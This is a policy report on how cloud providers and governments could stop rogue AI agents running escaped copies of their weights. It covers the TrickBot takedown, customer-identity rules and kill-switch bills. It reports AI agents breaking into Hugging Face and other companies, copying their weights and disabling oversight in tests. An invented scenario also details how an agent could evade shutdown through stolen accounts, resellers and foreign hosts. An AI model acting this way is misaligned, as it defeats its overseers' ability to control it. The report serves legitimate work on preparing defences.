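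Microsoft did most of the investigation. *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) explains that the company's Digital Crimes Unit had spent years studying the botnet and working out which command servers were ordinary rented machines and which were infected household devices. On 6 October a federal court in Virginia granted Microsoft an order after the company argued that the criminals were abusing its trademark. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020) quotes Microsoft as saying that the court approved disabling the servers' IP addresses, making their contents inaccessible, suspending services to the operators and blocking their attempts to rent more servers. Hosting companies and telecoms firms then carried out these measures.

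The government's role was military. US Cyber Command attacked the botnet's infrastructure in a separate operation, CyberScoop reports, while the court order mainly took American servers offline. Police and prosecutors would matter more if someone had to seize equipment or force a host to name its customer.

By 18 October, twelve days after the order, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. These included 62 of the original 69 and 58 of the 59 the criminals had tried to add. The other seven original servers were infected devices, including routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners. For some new servers, finding the machine, identifying its host, settling the legal method and disabling it took less than three hours in total. One host acted within six minutes of being told.

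These are the fastest times Microsoft chose to publish, and they came after years of preparation. Responders facing an unfamiliar agent would start without the knowledge gained from that preparation. Better tools may shorten the preparation. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that in a June 2026 case against two linked malware families, investigators using AI found connections in minutes that would otherwise have taken hours or days. Microsoft sells the AI tool it credits, and finding connections is only one part of such a case.

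Microsoft announced the operation against TrickBot on 12 October, and three days later the security firm Intel 471 reported that the botnet was working again, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's figure of 94 per cent is consistent with this because it covers only the servers Microsoft knew about. The computers were still infected, and the people behind the botnet could set up new servers. As they did so, Microsoft went back to court for further orders.

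The operation still slowed the criminals down. Intel 471 (2020) concluded that they had to put their effort into rebuilding instead of attacking victims, and saw them switch to a different program, BazarLoader. A new version of TrickBot appeared on 9 November, four weeks after the announcement. A few weeks of disruption was a reasonable result for an operation meant to protect an election.

It would be a poor result against a rogue agent that could use those weeks to entrench itself. But an agent whose copies all run on rented machines is in one way an easier target than TrickBot. TrickBot's servers only gave orders, and its owners were somewhere else and could rebuild it. The agent would have no owner elsewhere to do that, so responders could remove it by stopping every machine and securing every copy of its files.

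### What providers cannot see or reach

A provider can see how many machines a customer rents, how busy they are, how much data they send and who pays, but it generally doesn't know what the machines are computing. In its contract, AWS agrees not to look at customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law, and recommends encryption as one way to protect that content. To a provider, a rogue agent running a model on eight-chip servers would look much like a small AI company.

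An agent is even harder to stop if it uses a real customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they took over a machine that a Modal customer was renting. The provider then has no false name to discover, and the payments are genuine. The AWS contract makes customers responsible for whatever happens under their account, authorised or not, but suspending the account would also shut down the customer's legitimate business.

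Resellers add another layer between the provider and the user. AWS forbids its customers to resell its services, but other cloud services are resold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule, warns that foreign resellers of American services might not track who their customers are. Investigators who demand the name of a machine's user may therefore get only the reseller's name. The proposed rule also notes that attackers can quickly move to replacement servers after an attack.

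A small foreign host may have nobody answering the phone at night, and an American court order doesn't bind a company with no presence in the United States.

If agents run on chips that someone owns and keeps in an office, or on computers the agents have broken into, there is no cloud provider to stop them. Only the owner, the internet provider or the electricity company can cut them off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as fairly straightforward, but says that tracking down copies on consumer hardware or a botnet could be "effectively impossible". Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested making chips that stop working without a valid licence. Countries would have to agree to build this into all leading chips, and it would not affect chips already in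 use.

### Rules on customer identity

Providers would find it easier to trace an agent if they had to establish who their customers were. Banks have long had such "know your customer" duties. The US Department of Commerce proposed similar ones for cloud computing in January 2024, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. American providers would have had to:

- verify the identity of their foreign customers
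- make sure that foreign resellers did the same
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or people, and exempted providers with good programmes against abuse. It had earlier asked companies about their existing practice and learned that the information they collected varied, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

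The department never finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and the White House revoked the one on AI in January 2025, according to a presidential notice published by govinfo. The other, a 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, remains in effect, so the department could presumably revive at least the identity checks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in spring 2026, confirms that American providers still had no binding duty to verify customers.

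The US government has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) says that the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to chips, passed the House in January and was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. The Senate's text would cover companies that rent out bare machines but not managed services that train models for a customer. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends closing that gap. A separate draft in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require providers to verify foreign customers and report certain ones to the intelligence agencies.

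The government then acted without waiting for Congress. Since 2009 it had treated cloud access as outside export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exception by requiring a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres will have to look more closely at where their large customers are based, but the rule creates no general duty to check identity and would not cover a rogue agent with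 a shell company in Delaware.

The 2024 proposal would probably have missed that company too, because it covered only foreign customers. Even checking every customer's identity would mainly help after an agent was detected, by making it quicker to trace who was responsible. It might delay an agent that had to find a person to sign up for it, but would do little against one using a stolen account. Some companies that commented on the proposal expected capable criminals to get around it.

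*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that, besides checking customers' identities, cloud providers should secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes extending identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, to payment services and freelance-work sites. That would make it harder for rogue agents to earn money to pay for computing, and those businesses might notice an agent before its cloud provider did.

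Even the modest version has drawn objections. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to worries abroad about privacy, dependence on American companies and the reach of American law. The article in Issues in Science and Technology responds to the charge of surveillance by arguing that providers would report who their customers are, not what they compute. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the checks would not reveal a rogue agent with valid identity documents.

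### An illustrative case: 200 machines at five providers

The following case is illustrative. The machines, providers and times are invented, except where they draw on figures given earlier.

Suppose an agent has copied its weights out and rents 200 eight-chip servers (1,600 chips) from five providers. By the earlier estimate for a very large model, that is enough to run about 3,000 agents at once. Providers A and B are in the United States, C and D are in Germany, and E is a small host in a country that has no arrangement for quick cooperation with either. A rents 80 servers to what looks like an AI start-up, and B rents 50 to several accounts. The agent rents 40 from C through the account of a medical software company whose keys it has stolen. It rents 20 from D through a reseller and the other ten from E.

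| Time after the complaint | Provider | Machines stopped | Still running | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | A | 80 | 120 | A victim's complaint and A's own contract |
| **3 hours** | B | 50 | 70 | A warning from A |
| **5 hours** | C | 40 | 30 | A warning, and confirmation from the software company |
| **12 hours** | D | 20 | 10 | The reseller's help |
| **4 days** | E | 10 | 0 | A request between governments |

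In the first hour, a victim complains to provider A about an attack from one address. A can isolate that machine within minutes. Its staff then see that the same customer rents 79 other machines with similar traffic, and the contract allows them to suspend all 80. They can do this without outside help, but they have to decide that a paying customer is dangerous based on one complaint.

**Hours one to five.** A's traffic records show connections to B and C. Neither has had a complaint, so without a warning they might go on renting to the agent for weeks. If A passes on the addresses, B could act about as fast as the hosts did against TrickBot. C needs longer because it has to reach the software company and find out which machines are the company's. C can then revoke the stolen keys and isolate only the 40 machines the company doesn't recognise.

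Provider A might be wiser to wait before suspending the start-up. Doing so in the first hour alerts the copies at the other four providers, and those copies can start renting replacements. If A cut off only the attacking machine, as it might in any ordinary case of abuse, and the providers agreed to act together at hour five, the agent would have less chance to prepare, but its attacks might continue in the meantime. The choice would be much easier if the providers had agreed on it beforehand.

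In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that once agents operate across organisations, some failures are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The providers would need a shared contact list, permission to exchange customers' details and some reason to trust one another's warnings. Setting that up during a crisis is slow, as the response to the Conficker worm showed.

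From hour five to hour twelve, D knows only the reseller's identity. It can wait for the reseller to identify the 20 machines, or cut off all the reseller's customers. A worried provider might well cut them all off, and would then have to justify this to many customers who had done nothing wrong.

**After twelve hours,** E still hasn't replied. The other providers can refuse connections from E's addresses, which protects their customers but leaves the copies running. Only governments can do much from here. E's own government could compel it to act, and the American and German governments could ask it to do so through police or diplomatic channels. Four days is an optimistic guess for how long this would take if the three countries have not rehearsed it.

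Governments could also help in the first few hours by protecting providers from lawsuits over honest mistakes. AWS's contract already excludes liability to its customers for outages and caps most other claims at a year's fees, as far as the law allows. But a hospital that relied on the medical software company has no such contract with C, so C's lawyers might reasonably want immunity before they let staff disconnect anything on a rival's word.

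Ten machines could be enough to run one copy of a leading model, if its weights compress to about 5 terabytes. Whether four days is too long depends on how fast that copy adds machines. If it pays for them and doubles their number every 12 days, it would have about 13 after four days and return to 200 in 52 days. If it could steal machines at the rate seen with the easiest laboratory targets, doubling every 2.4 hours, it would return to 200 in about ten and a half hours. But that rate comes from small models, and stealing enough connected servers for a leading model would take much longer.

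### The case against relying on providers

Providers have little commercial reason to look for rogue agents that pay on time. At a dollar per chip per hour, the 80 machines at A bring in about $107,000 a week. Providers do have reasons to act against fraud, which costs them money, and against attacks on their own systems. They would be far more reluctant to stop an agent inside a leading AI developer's rented data centres, because they would have to cut off one of their largest customers.

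Acting quickly also risks suspending innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are rogue agents, and an automatic test that catches all ten but also wrongly flags one innocent customer in 10,000. It would flag about 110 accounts, 100 of them innocent. Some of those might run payment systems or emergency services. Staff could check each account before acting, but that would use up the time the automatic test was meant to save. A better compromise might be to isolate only the suspicious machines for an hour or two while a person reviews the case and decides whether to go further.

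Customers have few protections against a mistaken suspension. AWS decides for itself whether it has reasonable grounds, can keep charging during the suspension and owes little or nothing for the lost service. A provider doesn't need a judge's approval to suspend its own customer, whereas in the TrickBot case a judge considered Microsoft's evidence before anyone had to disable a server.

Governments can also use this freedom. AWS needs only a "request" from a government body to close a customer's account, although it will hand over the customer's content only where the law or a binding order requires it. Officials could make such a request within minutes to stop a rogue agent, but they could do so just as quickly against a customer they disliked.

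## Government shutdown powers and the deadlines written into law

A shutdown order is a government instruction to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or a data centre. It is legally binding, whereas a cloud provider can refuse an official's request to close a customer's account. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws that would let a member of the government issue shutdown orders, but neither country had passed such a law by early December 2026.

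### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly about the attack, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to it.

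The Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. Acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action once a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident is covered if an AI system:

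- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only one of these categories requires damage, so the government could act before a disaster. The trigger for an agent reaching its own weights is usefully early, because the agent has to reach them before it can copy them. The last category is very broad and, read literally, might include a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, which Stix and colleagues would class as a mere deviation.

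However, the government can use the emergency power only after a covered incident has happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, the phrase "credible risk" appears in a passage about the controls that companies might have to build, not in the emergency power.

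It is doubtful whether the Act would have applied to the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The Act also covers only systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A government lawyer could argue that agents attacking a real company are no longer in a test, since the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the Act does not define "other structured testing". The incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also began in tests, so the same dispute could arise in a future emergency, when there would be little time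 to resolve it.

The Act sets no deadline for the government's decision or for the shutdown itself. A company that receives an order must "as soon as practicable" preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied. Notifying users could alert an agent that is working through a stolen account, as could AWS's notice to suspended customers.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue from the system for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a system takes in about $27 million a day, so it could pay the maximum penalty and still have money left over. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

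The bill is still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. Even if the President signed it at the end of December, the rules requiring companies to maintain an off switch would not be due until the end of March.

### The amendment to Britain's cyber bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked with the campaign group ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs across several parties. The House of Commons debated the proposal on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

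UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow later regulations to give the Secretary of State a shutdown power, but would not create the power itself. The minister could then direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks would include large-scale disruption to essential services, severe harm to human life and serious damage to national security. The minister could act before a catastrophe happened, but only after networks had been compromised.

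The definitions leave out a rogue agent that secretly rents servers. The AI system must be one that a data centre has "used or deployed", which means it is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and such an agent is available to nobody. The government could argue that the underlying model is widely available, but that argument would fail for an unreleased model.

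Much of the amendment is about preparation. It would require data centres that train or run AI to have shutdown equipment, secure channels for receiving the order and regular exercises. RAND's players had found that the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out. These duties would partly fill both gaps, but only for data centres.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
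|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| **Who has to obey** | Companies that sell access to very expensive AI systems | Mainly data centre operators |
| **Trigger** | A covered incident that has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
| **Time allowed to obey** | Not fixed | Not fixed |
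| **First review** | Company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five days to decide | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate |
| **Court** | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | High Court, if officials use their enforcement powers |
| **Automatic expiry** | None | None |

Under the amendment, the High Court route applies only to the powers that officials would use against an operator suspected of breaking the rules, such as closing its premises or turning off its systems. The amendment doesn't mention an appeal against the original shutdown direction, although an operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

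Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea in September, and the BBC judged that this made it unlikely to become law, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The bill is close to finishing its passage. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

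The government does want some powers of its own. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported a week before the rejection that ministers were considering how to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October the government proposed a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objects that the clause would give officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections might prevent an incident, but they are too slow to stop one already under way.

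### What an order would add

A developer that wants to stop its agents doesn't need a government order. To order a stop in the hours before OpenAI began stopping its runs on 19 July, a government would have needed to understand the situation better than the company did.

A shutdown order is most clearly useful when a developer is mistaken or reluctant. When OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, an official with the same information who took it more seriously could have overruled them, if the law covered tests. A company might also be reluctant to switch off a model that many customers pay for. A binding order would give it a reason to do so and some defence if those customers sued.

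A shutdown order is much less effective once an agent has copied its weights elsewhere. The American bill applies to models, so the order would go to the developer, which no longer controls the copy. The British amendment applies to data centres, so it could reach an escaped copy, but only one in Britain. In the earlier example of 200 machines at five providers, the American order would leave all 200 running, and the British minister could do nothing because none of the machines was in Britain. If all 200 had been in one British data centre, a single direction might have stopped them.

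The British government itself has raised a similar objection. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was harsher, saying that switching off access to a model "will do little to protect you" from superintelligences built in the United States.

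Both are right that Britain can't control AI development abroad. But besides blocking access, the amendment would let the minister shut down machines on British soil. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a server near London, switching it off helps even if a company in California is building something worse. Kokotajlo's objection is decisive only if the danger is a superintelligence that could win from anywhere.

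Shutting down a whole data centre would also do harm. Sobel told the Commons that most British data centres are in Greater London, and quoted the government's view that such centres support almost all economic activity. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 per cent of the country's public cloud market. An order to close one of their sites could disconnect public services unrelated to the agent. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* makes the related criticism that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. The amendment does let the minister target a single AI system, which would be far less disruptive if the operator could identify it.

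The United States has already restricted a model without a shutdown law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department issued export controls temporarily blocking access to new Anthropic models. Lieu's office says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities. Onwurah described the measure as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to one model, Fable 5. This was much narrower than a shutdown and would not have stopped a rogue agent running inside Anthropic.

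The duty to maintain an off switch may prove more useful than the power to order its use. OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every running version of its research model's family. A company required to keep a tested way of stopping each of its systems might shut them down in hours, with or without an order. The American bill limits this duty to systems that companies sell to others, which is a weakness because METR's work suggests that rogue agents could start with the models companies use internally.

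### When a government would find out

Under the Act, a company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Other rules allow less time:

- **Britain's cyber bill** would require data centres, essential services and certain digital companies to give an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours.
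- **California's SB 53** allows 15 days for most serious incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI** asks the companies that have signed it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. This includes a model copying its own weights out. The limit is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure.
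- **China's rules on cybersecurity incidents** are the strictest. Operators of critical infrastructure have to report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

The table shows when each deadline would have fallen for OpenAI in the July attack, leaving aside whether the rule would have covered it. The first date assumes that the company became aware of the incident on 27 June, when staff traced the suspicious scan to a test. The second assumes it became aware on 19 July, when its response began.

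| Deadline | Example | Report due if aware on 27 June | Report due if aware on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | China, critical infrastructure | 27 June | 19 July |
| **24 hours** | Britain's initial notice | 28 June | 20 July |
| **72 hours** | New York | 30 June | 22 July |
| **5 days** | EU code, serious cyber breach | 2 July | 24 July |
| **15 days** | AI Kill Switch Act | 12 July | 3 August |

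The agents first ran commands at Hugging Face on 11 July. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, the five-day deadline for warning a government would have fallen nine days before that, and the 15-day deadline one day after it. If the period had started on 19 July, every report would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. Only the one-hour deadline would have guaranteed the government a report before OpenAI began to stop the runs that afternoon. The 15-day deadline would have fallen after OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model.

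The starting date therefore matters more than whether the deadline is one day or five. A legal deadline doesn't settle the starting date, because the company's own staff decide whether they are looking at an incident. People who thought on 27 June that a test could safely continue would have been very unlikely to report it to the government that day. Even a one-hour deadline would have had no effect on Anthropic's January break-in until August.

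Even 24 hours could be too long for agents that spread by theft. The earlier estimates based on Palisade's easy targets range from a handful to almost a thousand copies after a day. A fleet that paid for its chips and doubled every 12 days would grow by only 6 per cent in a day, but would more than double before a 15-day report was due.

Victims may report incidents sooner than developers do. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Britain's bill would make use of victims' reports by sending them to the National Cyber Security Centre as well as to regulators, including reports of breaches that have not yet interrupted a service. But those reports might not reach AI specialists quickly. One amendment before the Commons in June would have given the country's incident response team 72 hours to pass technical details of AI-related incidents to the UK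 AI Security Institute. With the initial 24 hours, the process could take up to four days.

Customers could hear even later. According to Business Quarter, affected companies would have to warn them only after sending the full report, which can take up to three days. If an agent has stolen a customer's password, that customer needs the warning immediately. Some customers may also distrust the warning, because genuine messages asking people to change their passwords look much like fraudulent ones. Companies could prepare by agreeing in advance how customers can check that a warning is genuine.

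American rules may change again under the FRONTIER Act, another bill before the House. Its original version would have stopped states from adding new incident-reporting duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal standard. A state deadline of 72 hours might then survive alongside a weaker national one.

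### Claims about speed

None of the five supporters quoted by Lieu's office gives a number of hours or days within which a government must act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute comes closest, warning that AI systems will soon be able to run cyberattacks "at machine speed". As evidence of the danger, he cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are a good reason to require an off switch, but they don't show how quickly someone would have to use it.

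In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that Congress should pass the bill this year because models are already breaking into other companies without authorisation. A country might well need the law this year even if it would later have a week to decide whether to use it.

Clement-Jones called the British powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure. His argument assumes that officials could recognise such a system in time. In their RAND study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues argued more cautiously for preparing, but they lacked a clear threshold for declaring an emergency. The American bill provides one by listing covered incidents. The list may be too broad in some places and too narrow in others, but officials could start from it instead of arguing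 about what loss of control means.

### Safeguards that fit the time available

Neither proposal requires a judge to approve an order in advance. The obvious reason is speed, but judges can act quickly, and many courts keep one on call for urgent applications. Gathering evidence usually takes longer than getting a judge's approval, as it did with both TrickBot and the July attack, so waiting three hours for a judge to read the papers would hardly have changed the outcome.

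Prior approval is a more serious obstacle when officials already know where the agent is running and it is spreading fast. A minister could then reasonably issue an order before a judge approves it, if the order were narrow. Isolating 50 identified servers for a day is much easier to justify without prior approval than closing a data centre or withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves in advance. Approval could be fast, but it would come from another part of the same government.

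Automatic expiry works better for an emergency that unfolds over hours. A government could order a shutdown immediately, and the order would lapse after 48 hours unless a judge renewed it. By then officials should have logs and other evidence they lacked at the start. An agent with dormant copies could wait for the order to lapse, so the judge would need to be able to extend it while officials kept searching for the copies.

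The American bill has no such limit, so an order would stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. The British amendment would make restarting even harder, because a data centre could resume work only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. These conditions are sensible after a real emergency, but after a false alarm they could keep customers waiting while the operator met them.

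Both proposals rely mainly on review after the shutdown, which can work however short the response window is but can leave a wrongly targeted company without its product for some time. Under the American bill, the company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, while the order remained in force. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. This process could take a week, in which a company earning $10 billion a year from the system would lose about $190 million in revenue. The bill offers no compensation, whereas the British amendment would let the High Court award some, at least where officials had used their enforcement powers.

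Such a procedure is defensible if the government has only hours, but harder to defend if it has weeks, because officials would then have time to hear from the company and go to a judge before switching anything off. The American bill requires the action to be proportionate to how immediate the incident is, but it lets the Secretary use the same fast procedure in every case. If agents can grow only as fast as they can pay for chips, waiting three days for a hearing would do fairly little harm and could prevent a mistaken shutdown.
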